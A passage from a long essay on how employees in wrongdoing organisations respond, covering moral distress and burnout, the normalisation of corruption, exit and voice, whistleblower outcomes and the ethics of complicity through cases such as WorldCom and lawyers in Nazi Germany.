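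*The Impact of Moral Stress on Turnover Intention in Shift-Working Nurses* (Harris, Pallesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 477 Norwegian nurses, the link between moral stress and burnout was stronger in those who scored high on conscientiousness. Psychologists use that word to mean being organised, diligent and self-controlled, which a person can be while committing fraud, so the result doesn't show that more ethical people suffer more. The researchers measured stress, burnout and thoughts of leaving in the same survey, so the order in which these arose is again a guess.

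### From feeling too much to feeling nothing

Depersonalisation, a loss of empathy and concern for patients, was the measure that predicted distress in the Toronto study. Emotional exhaustion rose and fell roughly with the waves of the pandemic, so people seem to have recovered somewhat between them. But depersonalisation went up in every survey, from an average of 4.8 to 7.5 out of 30.

Exhaustion may turn into something closer to assimilation through detachment. *From moral distress to resilient ethical climate among general practitioners* describes a breaking point after which a clinician reaches "ethical stillness", a lack of feeling that protects her from further hurt. Similarly, Rosen and colleagues place burnout at the end of a continuum, where the person has no distress or moral investment left. *Why Are Healthcare Providers Leaving Their Jobs?* notes that nobody has yet confirmed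 this view empirically.

Nikolic suggests that the numb nurse described by researchers on distress and the employee who no longer notices violations, described by researchers on misconduct, may be the same person. He separates the causes, because numbness is a loss of feeling, while misconduct researchers usually describe a way of thinking that excuses the act. A numb nurse may still say, if asked, that the treatment is wrong. She has in a sense kept her standards, but she no longer feels moved to act on them.

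### How wrongdoing becomes normal

People can also lose their standards without being exhausted. *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) describes three processes that make corruption seem ordinary.

The first is institutionalisation, in which a corrupt decision works and becomes part of how the organisation operates. WorldCom's "Close the Gap" procedure, with its standing list of accounting "opportunities", seems to be an example. Once a procedure exists, an employee can follow it without deciding anything, so she has fewer occasions to ask whether it is right.

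The second process is rationalisation, in which members develop reasons why the practice is acceptable or even admirable. Sullivan asked his accountants to help him get through the quarter, which made a false entry seem like an act of loyalty.

The third is socialisation, in which newcomers learn to see the practice as permissible. A soldier who joins a squad whose cleverest member takes the online course nine times may learn that this is how squads take the course. He never has to overcome a scruple, because nobody presents it to him as a choice.

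The processes reinforce one another. A newcomer finds the excuse easier to believe because the practice is routine, and each newcomer who joins in makes it more routine. Anand told the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* that the behaviour "creeps up on people" who did not set out to be corrupt. But the behaviour doesn't always start small. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a firm where lying had been central to the business since it was founded, and employees accepted it as part of the work. They found that the three processes had to fit together more closely there than in studies of corruption.

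This model is built from earlier research and well-known cases, and it doesn't measure what share of newcomers resist. Researchers who start from organisations where corruption became normal will also tend to miss those where somebody stopped it early.

### Excuses that leave the standard in place

The psychologist Albert Bandura explained how a person could take part in such a practice and feel little guilt. In his theory, people usually keep to their standards because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. But they don't condemn themselves automatically, and they have ways of preventing it, which Bandura called moral disengagement.

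Several of them appear in the earlier cases. Army officers used a milder name for false reporting, "checking the box". Vinson reasoned that an admired finance chief must know better than she did, which shifted responsibility to him. Wells Fargo staff counted only fees and penalties as harm to customers, so they could believe that the unwanted accounts did no harm. People can also compare their conduct with something worse, spread the blame over a group, or tell themselves that the act serves a good cause.

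A good cause is sometimes a real justification. The captain who falsified a bomb report to keep a platoon leader in post thought he was saving lives, and he may have been right. An outsider can't tell a sound reason from an excuse just by hearing it. It may help to ask whether the person would accept the same reason from a stranger. In Vinson's case, the question is whether she would have accepted "the finance chief approved it" from an accountant at a company whose shares she owned.

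Disengagement differs from assimilation, in the two-outcome claim's sense, because the person's standards stay the same. She still thinks false accounts are wrong but doesn't count her own among them. If she moved to an honest company, her old judgement should return fairly quickly, whereas someone who had adopted WorldCom's standards would take them with her. The claim's defenders rarely make this distinction, though it would matter to a new employer.

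### Small steps and sudden jumps

Bandura's theory and the Ashforth and Anand model both suggest that people go further wrong if they start with something minor, because they then have to excuse only a small step at a time. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment of 1963 is the best-known apparent example. He told 40 men to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, and to go up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450 in 30 steps. The shocks were fake, but the men didn't know that, and 26 went on to the last switch.

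Milgram did not ask a second group to start at 450 volts, so his result can't show that the small steps mattered. *The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) made that comparison for cheating. Over several rounds, some participants had opportunities to cheat that grew gradually, while others met the large opportunity suddenly. The gradual group cheated more when they reached it. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, since people who have excused a small act can stretch that excuse to cover a slightly larger one. They could also weaken the effect. In one experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand prevented cheating.

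Other researchers found the opposite for bribery. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs reports four experiments in which people were more likely to do something seriously corrupt when the chance came all at once rather than gradually.

Both findings could be right, because small steps make each decision easier but also give people more chances to stop. If 80% of people go on at each of three steps, about 51% reach the end. A single sudden offer would corrupt more people than that if 60% accepted it, but fewer if only 40% did. In an organisation, routine can remove the chances to stop. Bankers at Wells Fargo, for example, had daily sales targets, and nobody asked them each day whether they wanted to continue.

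The slope in Vinson's case was in the excuses, which became much weaker, rather than in the amounts. Her first false entry was larger than the transfer that Sullivan wanted the following spring, but she could see it as an aggressive use of a legitimate procedure. Her own controller thought that nothing could justify the later transfer.

All of these experiments were short and involved strangers, so participants didn't risk disappointing colleagues or losing health insurance. The experiments can show that the order of temptations affects behaviour, but not that a person's standards have changed, since someone may cheat in the last round and still believe that cheating is wrong.

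### Roles that keep judgement out

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought a person could keep good standards all her life and still never apply them to her work. His paper "Social Structures and Their Threats to Moral Agency" (1999) begins with a man he calls J, who scheduled trains in Germany. J had learned early on that his job was to make the trains run on time and that what they carried was not his concern. During the war the trains carried munitions, and they carried Jews to the death camps. J later said he had not known, and that it wasn't for someone in his position to know.

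MacIntyre asks whether that could excuse him, and works out what a person needs to be a moral agent. She has to see herself as more than the sum of her roles and trust her own judgement enough to question the standards each role sets. She also needs other people who can call her to account as a whole person, because nobody's judgement stays reliable without criticism.

MacIntyre argues that modern societies make all of this difficult because they divide life into compartments. The office, the family and the voluntary association each have their own norms and treat the others' norms as out of place. A manager may teach her children never to mislead anyone and then approve a misleading brochure. She sees no contradiction, because at work the question is whether the brochure meets the legal requirements. People who adapt easily between compartments may even consider this a skill. MacIntyre sets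 two virtues against this division of life. Integrity limits how far a person will adapt to each role, and constancy keeps her to the same purposes over time.

MacIntyre doesn't excuse J. Keeping the compartments apart takes continual effort, since J had to avoid questions that would have occurred to anyone. He thinks people in such a society help to create their own ignorance and share responsibility for it.

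This adds another way to become complicit, without exhaustion or a change of standards. J could have worked for decades without distress and still have condemned murder if anyone had asked him about it at home. The coin-toss experiments on bankers test a small part of this idea, and their conflicting results suggest that roles don't divide everyone as thoroughly as MacIntyre feared.

His argument also assumes that the standards people apply at home are the better ones, but a role's standards are often stricter. An auditor who would never report her brother's undeclared cash job may report a client for the same thing, and investors are better off because she doesn't apply her family standards at work. A person needs some standpoint from which to judge her roles, but she doesn't need to behave the same way in all of them.

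### Virtues that harm the person who has them

An employee who resists all of this may be no better off, according to the American philosopher Lisa Tessman. Aristotle held that virtues normally help the person who has them to live well, but Tessman argues in *Burdened Virtues* (2005) that oppression can break this connection. People who fight injustice need traits such as lasting anger and a readiness to sacrifice. These traits are admirable because they help the struggle, but they can damage the lives of the people who have them.

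Tessman's discussion of sensitivity to suffering comes closest to the two-outcome claim. When there is a great deal of suffering, a person either stays open to it and is in anguish, or shuts it out and becomes indifferent. Aristotle would look for the right amount of sensitivity between these extremes. Tessman doubts that there is a comfortable middle, because someone who attends to half of the suffering is still in anguish about that half and indifferent to the rest.

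Tessman was writing about oppressed groups and political movements, so her argument needs some adapting for an office. An internal auditor at a company where fraud is common, for example, does her job well only if she assumes that friendly colleagues may be lying to her. The same suspicion that protects the investors makes her lonely at work and may carry over into her life at home, so her loneliness doesn't mean she has failed to cope.

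This differs from what the hospital researchers measured. The auditor might sleep soundly and show no burnout on any test, and Tessman could still say that the auditor's life was worse than it should have been. Tessman may well be right, but her argument supports the two-outcome claim only if this kind of loss counts as being worn down. If it does, the strong reading becomes almost impossible to refute, because people who keep their standards in a bad organisation nearly always lose something.

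### People who stay and seem well

Some people stay for years and appear to keep both their health and their standards. In the American survey, about half of the nurses felt burnt out once a month or less. *Moral Distress, Burnout, Turnover Intention, and Coping Strategies among Korean Nurses* found that some nurses dealt with moral distress actively and thought they had grown through it, while others coped passively or badly. Some nurses began with active methods and later slid into passive ones, so a researcher who met them early would have thought they were coping well.

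Low distress on its own says little about which outcome a person has reached:

| State | Thinks the conduct at work is wrong | Thinks the same conduct is wrong elsewhere | Distress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhausted | Yes | Yes | High |
| Disengaged, or divided between roles | No, or never considers it | Yes | Low |
| Assimilated | No | No | Low |
| Numb | Yes, if asked | Yes | Low |
| Standards and health intact | Yes | Yes | Low or manageable |

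A burnout questionnaire separates only the first row from the others. Asking people to judge the same conduct at another company would separate two more rows. The numb person and the healthy one would still give the same answers, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to find out whether each ever acts on her judgement. Boden, Maunder and their colleagues asked nurses how they felt about their work, but didn't track what the nurses thought was right.

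Long-serving staff are also a misleading sample. Suppose 100 people with good standards join an organisation, and each year a tenth of those who remain burn out and leave. After ten years 35 are left, all well. Someone who interviewed them would conclude that the organisation does conscientious people no harm, although a newcomer has only about a one in three chance of lasting that long. Boden and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own data, where long-serving nurses were less likely to leave. The two-outcome claim doesn't cover the 65 who left, but it would be odd to count their departure as evidence that staying is safe.

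The managers in comfortable niches at the companies Jackall studied are perhaps the best-documented people of this kind, but their jobs did not require anything like Vinson's false entries. The objection therefore refutes a claim about everyone in an unethical organisation, but not a claim limited to people whose own duties require wrongdoing.

Nikolic has proposed a study that could help settle whether conscience wears people down. Researchers would enrol clinicians at several hospitals, measure their moral distress at the start and their moral sensitivity over two or three years, and record who left. If it does, the most distressed should leave more often and those who stay should become less sensitive, even after allowing for workload. He presents this as a hypothesis, and he expects hospitals to differ, since good leaders can turn one person's worry into a shared response.

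He also warns about the resilience training and wellness courses that hospitals often offer distressed staff. If conditions don't change, he argues, a course that persuades a nurse not to resign may only keep her in the job until she becomes emotionally numb. The hospital would record lower turnover and count the course as a success.

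## Objecting openly, refusing and leaving

An employee who knows about a wrong can resist it in secret or put up with it, but she can also object under her own name, refuse to do her part, or resign. The two-outcome claim excludes these further options through premise 3, that open action brings punishment or changes nothing, and premise 4, that she stays. The strong reading, on which deception and being worn down are the only outcomes, therefore holds only where a person would lose a lot by leaving and the organisation punishes or ignores those who object. Both conditions vary greatly between organisations, and can also vary greatly between two people in the same office.

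### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for leaving and objecting, "exit" and "voice", come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people who are dissatisfied with a group can leave it or try to persuade its leaders and other members to change. Exit ends a person's own part in what the group does. Leaders can also learn from it that something is wrong, if they notice who is leaving and why.

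Loyal members are reluctant to leave a group, and Hirschman thought this could keep them there long enough to try to improve it. But loyalty can also keep people quiet, and Scott Sullivan relied on that at WorldCom.

When leaving is easy, there can be less open objection, because the members who care most about a group's standards, and would have complained the most, are often the first to leave. The survey of Brazilian officials suggested that secret resisters may also leave early.

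In a later essay, Hirschman explained that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, while voice required time, effort and perhaps money. The assumption about exit is reasonable for a customer switching brands of soap, but it doesn't fit Betty Vinson, whose family depended on her health insurance. Hirschman reconsidered his view of voice instead. The protests of 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, reminded him that people sometimes find speaking out worthwhile in itself.

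### Comparing the choices

Suppose a chemist at a water company learns that her managers are reporting false lead levels. Stopping them would do 100 units of good (all numbers here are invented). If she objects openly, she has a 10% chance of stopping them and a 50% chance of suffering retaliation that does her 60 units of harm. If she pretends to go along and secretly sends the true readings to the regulator, she has a 60% chance of stopping them and a 20% chance that her managers will catch her, which would do her 100 units of harm. The lying itself does her 15 units of harm. She could also take another job, which would do her 10 units of harm.

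| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object openly | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | −20 |
| Deceive the company | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.2 × 100 + 15 = 35 | 25 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Deceiving the company is clearly her best choice. It would remain better than leaving until the chance of getting caught reached 55%.

If she can't bring herself to lie, or has no safe way to reach the regulator, keeping quiet is her best remaining option, with a value of 0. But if she expects silence to wear her down, and puts that damage at more than 10, she should leave.

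She might put up with much more in a town where nobody else employs chemists. Leaving could do her 50 units of damage. Retaliation would hurt more too, because she would have nowhere to go if the company dismissed her. If retaliation does her 100 units of damage instead of 60, the value of objecting falls to −40. She should then keep quiet unless she expects silence to do her more than 40 units of damage. The two-outcome claim describes this position, which depends on the local job market as well as the company.

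In a better-run company, objecting can be the better choice. If it works 40% of the time and brings retaliation only 10% of the time, it is worth 40 − 6 = 34, compared with 25 for deception. Neither improvement is enough alone. Objecting is worth 4 if only the retaliation rate improves, and 10 if only the chance of success does. A company that stopped punishing objectors but still ignored them would therefore give the chemist more reason to deceive it than to object.

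She could also refuse to sign the false readings without complaining more widely. Suppose this has a 5% chance of stopping the practice and a 20% chance of bringing the same retaliation. It is then worth 5 − 12 = −7, slightly better than leaving. The executives Jackall interviewed also tolerated refusals more than public objections. A quiet refusal lets the chemist keep her standards without deceiving anybody, but another chemist will probably sign instead, and she may find it hard to work alongside him.

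Hirschman's revised view of voice also applies here. If the chemist values speaking out for its own sake at more than 45, she should object even at the original company, where she will probably fail. Some people do seem to value speaking out in this way, and they will look irrational in a model that includes only results.

The comparison also assumes that moral and personal harms belong on one scale, which is questionable. The 100 is mostly other people's health, and the 60 is mostly her own income and peace of mind. If she gave other people's health only half as much weight, deceiving the company would be worth 30 − 35 = −5, and she would do better to keep quiet. Someone else might think that lying is simply wrong and refuse to give it a number. The calculation can show how her choice depends on the company's behaviour, but she still has to decide how to weigh a stranger's health against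 her salary.

### Why people object together or not at all

A company can dismiss one chemist much more easily than a whole laboratory, so each chemist is safer from retaliation if the others object too. The discussion so far has ignored this effect. The earlier example of five engineers, who needed three refusals to stop a release, also assumed that they were all equally willing to take risks. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens when people differ.

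He gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will. At that point, she thinks the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

Suppose the laboratory has ten chemists, one at each threshold from 0 to 9. The chemist with a threshold of 0 objects first. Her objection prompts the chemist with a threshold of 1 to object, their two objections prompt the chemist with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have objected. If the second chemist's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still object, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people, so she would remain the only objector.

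If *r* people have objected so far, the total after the next round is the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. The process stops when a round adds no one. It stops at ten objectors in the first laboratory and at one in the second, although the average threshold is only slightly higher in the second (4.6 rather than 4.5).

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. A manager at the second laboratory would see one person complaining and nine working. He might reasonably decide that the complainer was a crank, but her colleagues are almost exactly as unhappy as the people at the first laboratory.

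Resignations can have the same effect. If the chemist with a threshold of 0 finds another job, none of the remaining nine objects, even though they feel just as they did before. This is a precise version of Hirschman's worry about exit.

People don't follow thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a probability. If someone's threshold is *T* per cent of the group and *L* per cent are already acting, she acts with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))). A smaller *m* makes her less predictable. In a group of ten, someone waiting for one more colleague is 10 percentage points short of her threshold. With *m* at 0.2, one of the values used in the paper, she has about a 12% chance of acting anyway in each round.

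Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made groups more predictable, though one might expect the opposite. A gap in the thresholds no longer stops the process permanently, because someone eventually acts before their threshold is reached and others follow. Randomness can even start the process in a group where nobody has a threshold of 0. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

This should comfort people who hope their colleagues will eventually join them, but it probably applies better to riots than to offices. A lone objector has to keep her job while the others decide whether to join her. If the company dismisses her the next day, it removes the example they might have followed and shows them that they could be dismissed for objecting too.

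Colleagues also have to know that an employee has objected. The four people who objected to Sullivan's transfer in the spring of 2001 did so largely to their own superiors. An accountant elsewhere in the company who would have spoken up if four others had done so had little chance of finding out about them. Public objections are riskier for the person who makes them, but only public objections let colleagues see how many others object.

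People can get round this problem by making conditional promises. Each of the ten chemists in the second laboratory would object if they knew the other nine would. They could each tell someone they trusted how many others would have to join them, and that person could announce the complaint once there were enough names. Vinson and her two colleagues didn't need anything so formal, because three people can talk to one another before they refuse.

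### What happened to employees who exposed frauds

The best-known figures on employees who speak up come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which analysed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For each case, the researchers searched roughly 800 news articles to find out which person or organisation first brought the fraud to light. This was not always the one the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

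Employees revealed 17% of the frauds that came out through somebody other than the company's management or board. No other group revealed as many. Auditors accounted for about 10% and the securities regulator for 7%, although looking for such things is part of their job. (If we include the frauds that companies disclosed themselves, the employees' share falls to 12%.)

Dyck and colleagues then looked at what happened to the employees. They knew the whistleblower's name in 17 of the 27 cases they examined. Of those 17 employees, 14 (82%) reported being dismissed, resigning under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. Of the other three, one was a finance chief who claimed to have lost $19 million, including legal costs and the loss of his job, and another was an executive who left a year later. Only the third, David Armitage, an engineer at the lottery company GTECH, is listed as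 having suffered no loss of position or other harm.

If retaliation is 82% likely, then with the original figures the chemist's objection would need about a 49% chance of success to break even, and 74% to be as good as deception. But the 82% figure is uncertain because it relies on employees' allegations. Some had sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had dismissed them for objecting or whether they had exposed the fraud in revenge for being dismissed. Not all of the 17 were innocent bystanders, either. Weston Smith, a vice-president at HealthSouth, was sentenced to 27 months in prison. In about a third of the named cases, the desire to avoid legal liability seems to have played a part.

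The sample also leaves out employees whose objections worked inside the company. If an accountant objects and her boss corrects the books, there is no scandal or lawsuit to bring her into the data. Cynthia Cooper isn't on the list of employee whistleblowers either, presumably because WorldCom announced the fraud itself after her team had found it. Employees who objected, lost their jobs and never managed to expose anything are missing too. Nobody knows which group is larger, so 82% could be too high or too low for open objectors in general.

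The figure supports premise 3 more than the conclusion, because the claim is about people who stay, and a dismissed objector has been driven out. That may well be worse for her than either of the two outcomes in the claim.

In the remaining ten cases the whistleblower was not publicly named, which Dyck and colleagues take as a sign that people expected to suffer for speaking. Some clearly did hide, such as the author of an anonymous letter about the gas company Nicor. An employee who sends such a letter to stop a fraud, but says nothing at work, is practising principled deception. But six of the ten entries describe groups, including unionised maintenance workers at the airline America West, doctors at PhyCor and the corporate accounting group at Footstar. A union that complains isn't necessarily hiding, and the people in these groups may have found safety in numbers, as Granovetter's model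 would predict.

Journalists fared better. Of those who revealed a fraud, 18% had a better job a year later and none had a worse one. Among comparable reporters at the same publications, 10% had moved up and 12% had moved down. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider revealed it. The samples are small, with 17 journalists and 16 auditors, but the pattern makes sense because journalists don't depend on the company they expose, while auditors and employees do.

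### Lives after whistleblowing

For his book *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001), the political theorist C. Fred Alford interviewed whistleblowers and spent time with a support group for them. Many had lost their careers, and some had also lost their homes and marriages. Many were troubled most by losing beliefs they had taken for granted, such as that the law would protect them or that somebody in authority would want to know the truth. Several said they had no real choice, because they could not have lived with themselves if they had kept quiet.

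Objecting openly may not protect people from being worn down. Alford's whistleblowers kept their standards and deceived nobody, but many of them still ended up exhausted after they had left. However, people who have recovered and moved on have less reason to attend a support group, so his interviews probably overrepresent those who suffered most. Although the interviews show how bad things can get, they are poor evidence of how often that happens.

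Some of the cases that Dyck and colleagues collected turned out better, though usually more for the public than for the employee. Robert Arnold, a project manager at Citizens Utilities, lost his job or much of his responsibility, but the state sued and got lower rates for customers. Jim Alderson exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. He eventually received $70 million under a law that gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers.

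Carl Vogel's case is the clearest success for both sides. He became chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG, and within months he forced it to disclose its problems and resigned. Within a year he was running another company. His departure was both exit and voice, and it worked because investors pay attention when a new chief executive resigns. The researchers saw no sign that subordinates protected their reputations in the same way. They thought most employees could best avoid being tainted by a fraud by changing jobs quickly without exposing it.

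Open objection can also partly succeed without anyone outside noticing, as it did for Wells Fargo's regional leaders. Most successful objections probably go this way. An executive who wins a modest change and stays has avoided both outcomes, even if she wanted much more.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward because the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the externally detected frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The health-care figure represents only seven cases out of 17, but the difference remained when the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The three rewards they could confirm averaged $46.7 million. In the chemist's case, a reward paid only when open objection succeeds would have to be worth 450 to make objecting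 as attractive as deceiving, because she would have only a one-in-ten chance of receiving it. Legal protection against retaliation might also help, but the researchers found no evidence that the protection Congress introduced in 2002 had led more employees to come forward.

### Why people stay in jobs they want to leave

Vinson and most of the American nurses who planned to leave were still in their jobs more than a year later. This supports Premise 4, which can look like the weakest part of the argument because most employees are legally free to resign. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about his own years in such jobs, offers several reasons why people stay.

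Some of the obstacles to leaving are financial. One employee spent his first two years at a financial firm largely in training. In the first year he learned about markets in general, which he could use anywhere. For much of the second he learned about the firm's own problems and people, and this knowledge became worthless when he left. By his fifth year in another job, he was learning almost nothing that another employer would value, apart from some programming. The longer people stay, the more of their pay depends on knowledge that only their present employer needs.

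It usually takes time to recognise that an organisation routinely does wrong, but an ethical employee can leave most easily in her first year, when she knows least about the place. By the time she is sure, she may have a mortgage and a set of skills that suit one company. She could protect herself by saving money and learning things that other employers want, though this can be difficult.

Other reasons concern what people think of her. A job at a known firm gives her an easy answer when someone asks what she does, and it reassures landlords and relatives. Mowshowitz thinks he stayed at the financial firm months longer than he should have because he dreaded telling a different story, especially to his wife and himself. He says that families often want to feel that everything will be all right, and that a steady job at a large company gives them that feeling even when the job isn't very secure.

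A person may also have built her life around the job. After enough years, her friends are colleagues, her household spends what she earns, and small differences in rank matter more to her than they would to an outsider. Leaving then means giving up much of how she sees herself. Mowshowitz reports that when people finally admitted they hated their work, those close to them almost always supported them and had often noticed long before.

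He believes that far more people think they can't afford to leave than really can't. If he is right, premise 4 often holds because people overestimate what they would lose by leaving. Suppose the chemist would lose 10 by leaving but believes she would lose 50. She will stay and let the job wear her down, even though leaving would have done her fairly little harm. Premise 3 can also hold because of a mistaken belief, as it did for Vinson. A person can be trapped because she is too pessimistic about the job market and her managers.

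Mowshowitz's evidence is mainly his own experience and that of people he knows. His advice to quit, ideally today, suits someone with savings and skills in demand better than it suits a middle-aged accountant whose job insures her whole family. He accepts that some people can't leave, and suggests that they either stop seeking promotion and put their energy into life outside work, or take larger risks, such as standing up for what they believe in. He points out that being fired can be a relief for someone who already wants to leave, and may come with severance pay.

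Retaliation counts as a loss of 60 for an employee who wants to keep her job, but perhaps only 15 for one who has already found another. For the second employee, objecting openly is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, which is better than leaving quietly, even though her chance of stopping the wrong is still only one in ten. An employee who has decided to leave is therefore often well placed to speak up, provided she does so before giving notice and hasn't signed away the right to talk about what she saw.

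## Whether it is right to stay, and to deceive

Deceiving the water company was the chemist's best choice in the earlier comparison, but that comparison treated the lie as just one more drawback. It rested on the assumptions that she was entitled to lie and that she could keep working there without doing wrong. Philosophers have argued about both assumptions, mostly with governments in mind. Global Anticorruption Blog's *How Corrupt Institutions Corrupt Decent People* points out that their arguments about serving a government one distrusts apply, with slight changes, to decent people who join a corrupt company.

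### The lesser evil

Someone who disapproves of her organisation can defend staying like this:

1. The organisation will do wrong whether or not I work there.
2. If I stay, I can reduce the harm.
3. My replacement would not.
4. If every choice leads to some evil, I should choose the smallest.
5. Therefore I should stay.

Hannah Arendt, a political thinker who had fled Nazi Germany, heard many versions of this argument after the war. Former officials said they had stayed to prevent something worse, and that the people who withdrew had cared only about their own souls. She answered them in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, which the Montréal Review republished in 2023.

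Arendt's best-known reply is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazi government introduced its measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated because they thought that refusing would make things worse. Arendt concluded that the government used lesser evils to condition officials and the public to accept evil as such. If she is right, an official who stays in order to reduce the harm may no longer recognise it as harm by the time she has a chance to reduce it.

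She also argued that staying is support. Children obey, she thought, but an adult who "obeys" a government is helping it, because no leader can do anything alone. If enough people had kept away from public posts, even without rebelling, the government would have been helpless. This challenges the first step of the argument, which may be true of one official but false of all of them together. Suppose ten lawyers administer a law that harms 5,000 people, and each lawyer's careful work spares 100 others. If one resigns, the law stays in force and 100 more people suffer. If all ten resign and the government can't replace them, nobody suffers under the law.

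That is a good reply to the ten lawyers as a group, but a weaker one to a lawyer who knows that the other nine will stay. Arendt had a different answer for that lawyer. She wrote that the people who refused to take part did not expect to change the world, but asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards. She accepted that they had given up responsibility for what happened to others, and thought their powerlessness excused them. The officials who stayed, however, claimed to have some power, and whether they did is partly a question of fact.

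### Two lawyers in Nazi Germany

David Luban, in *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), examines that question through the careers of two lawyers who stayed.

Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In 1935 he helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws, which reduced Jews to second-class status. Some Party radicals wanted the laws to cover anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent. Lösener fought to limit them mainly to people with at least three Jewish grandparents, and he later claimed to have protected as many as 100,000 people. He thought an appeal to pity would fail at once, so he used only practical arguments, such as the warning that a wide definition would turn many German families against the regime. He was sure that a more zealous official in his place would have done much more harm.

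He had to do terrible things to keep his place. He co-wrote an official commentary on the laws, and he drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He defended the letter as a way to stop the SS from killing them, and said he had first made sure that the plan was technically impossible. In December 1941 he learned that deported German Jews had died in a massacre near Riga, and he asked for a transfer, though he went on doing the job for months. The Gestapo arrested him after he sheltered a fugitive from the 1944 plot to kill Hitler.

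Luban sees no reason to doubt that Lösener fought the radicals and may have saved a great many lives. But most of the story comes from Lösener's own memoir and testimony, which leave out some awkward facts. In 1931 he gave a speech on "the Jewish Question", and boasted that it had led most of his audience of 450 to join the Party. Luban also argues that laws enshrining racism prepared the public for something far more extreme, a harm that Lösener's count of the people he saved leaves out.

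Helmuth James von Moltke already opposed the Nazis when he joined military intelligence in 1939 as an adviser on international law. He also secretly organised a group that planned a new German state for after Hitler's fall. At a meeting in 1941 he argued alone against 24 other officials to stop a decree that would make German Jews abroad stateless. He halted it temporarily, but the government issued it that November. "How is one to bear the burden of complicity?" he asked his wife in a letter. The regime executed him in 1945.

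Like Arendt, Moltke thought that officials who looked away were supporting the crimes, but he also thought decent people had a duty to keep crime within bounds, which could require them to stay. He is a counterexample to Arendt's prediction that people who stay lose their judgement. He worried a great deal about losing his, and he could say so to his wife and a circle of fellow opponents. Lösener fits the prediction better, although he too eventually reached something he could not accept.

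Luban concludes that Arendt's position is too stark and simple. He acknowledges that two such notable men can't represent ordinary officials, and nobody knows how many others stayed with the same intentions and achieved nothing. He also asks how much room an official has to resist before she loses her job. That seems to depend on the particular office as much as on the government, so a milder government doesn't always allow more room. Luban knows of an American government lawyer who told the Reagan administration that one of its tax policies was illegal and lost her job immediately, while Lösener's superiors protected him for years.

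Luban insists that he is comparing the choices officials face, and that today's populist leaders are not Hitler. Erica Newland, who was a lawyer in the US Justice Department for the first two years of the Trump administration, says in *Response* (2021) that she recognised the choice she and her colleagues had faced. Another reply, *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, objects that Luban concentrates too much on individuals. This matters in the case of the ten lawyers, because a biography of any one of them would record the 100 people she spared, while the 5,000 would appear only in a history of the whole office.

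### Degrees of complicity

Arendt's "support" makes a typist and a minister sound equally guilty. Luban draws on a 2013 book by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, *On Complicity and Compromise*, which treats complicity as a matter of degree. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for her own part, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. The two lawyers might compare like this:

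| Factor | Lösener | Moltke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badness of the wrong | Persecution that ended in mass murder | The same, and a war of aggression |
| Responsibility for his part | Took the post although the 1933 race laws had shocked him | Took the post knowing what the government was |
| Contribution | Helped to write the laws and decrees | Gave legal advice to the military |
| Shared purpose | In part, since he accepted racial separation but opposed persecution | None |

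Moltke comes out as less complicit, but still complicit. Lepora and Goodin don't think this settles whether he should have stayed, because a person can be complicit in a wrong and still have made the best choice available. Aid agencies faced this problem in the camps that held refugees after the Rwandan genocide, where food for the refugees also fed the killers among them. An agency could reasonably decide to stay, but it would still be responsible for helping the killers.

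Simply being present can also count as complicity. Lepora and Goodin call this "consorting", and they count it only if it contributes to the wrong, for example by making the wrongdoers think that others approve. Luban adds that a respected official who carries on as usual may lead doubtful colleagues to think that nothing much is wrong. An employee can reduce this effect by objecting openly, but not if she is deceiving her organisation, because the deception works only if she seems to approve.

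### Serving without keeping a balance sheet

The lawyer Shannon Prince doubts that anyone can avoid the problem by waiting for a good government. In her *Response* (2021) to Luban, she points out that George Washington ordered the destruction of Iroquois towns and that Abraham Lincoln's government hanged 38 Dakota men in the largest mass execution in American history. A person who refused to serve Lincoln over the hangings would have given up a chance to work against slavery.

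She thinks a decent person may serve on three conditions: they have an urgent enough reason, they won't come to confuse reducing an evil with committing a moderate amount of it, and they don't take part in bad acts believing that their good acts cancel out the bad ones.

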